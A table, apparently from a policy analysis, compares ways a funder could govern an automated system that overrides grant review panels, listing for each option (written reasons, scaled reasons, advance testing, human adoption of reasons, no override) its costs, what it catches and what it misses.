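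| Position | What it costs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for every override | Staff time on about 2,300 cases in 10,000, and a risk of stock phrases | Overrides that nobody can justify, including those of divided panels | Unfair patterns across cases, and people whose cases never reach a panel |
| Reasons scaled to the stakes and the vote | Less time, but some argument about which cases qualify | Overrides of united panels, which are the likeliest to be mistaken | Four-fifths of mistaken overrides, if only unanimous panels qualify |
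| Testing in advance instead of reasons | Follow-up studies, including some projects that the system would have declined | Poor accuracy, and bias against whole groups | Facts about one applicant that the system has no input for |
| A human who adopts the reasons | Staff with time to read the reviews and power to refuse the result | Grounds that nobody at the funder would defend | Deference to the system, and prejudice that a skilled writer can rationalise |
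| No automated override | 631 extra mistakes with a 90 per cent accurate system, and none below about 84 per cent | Every refusal in which software alone defeats a panel | Mistakes that most of the panel makes |
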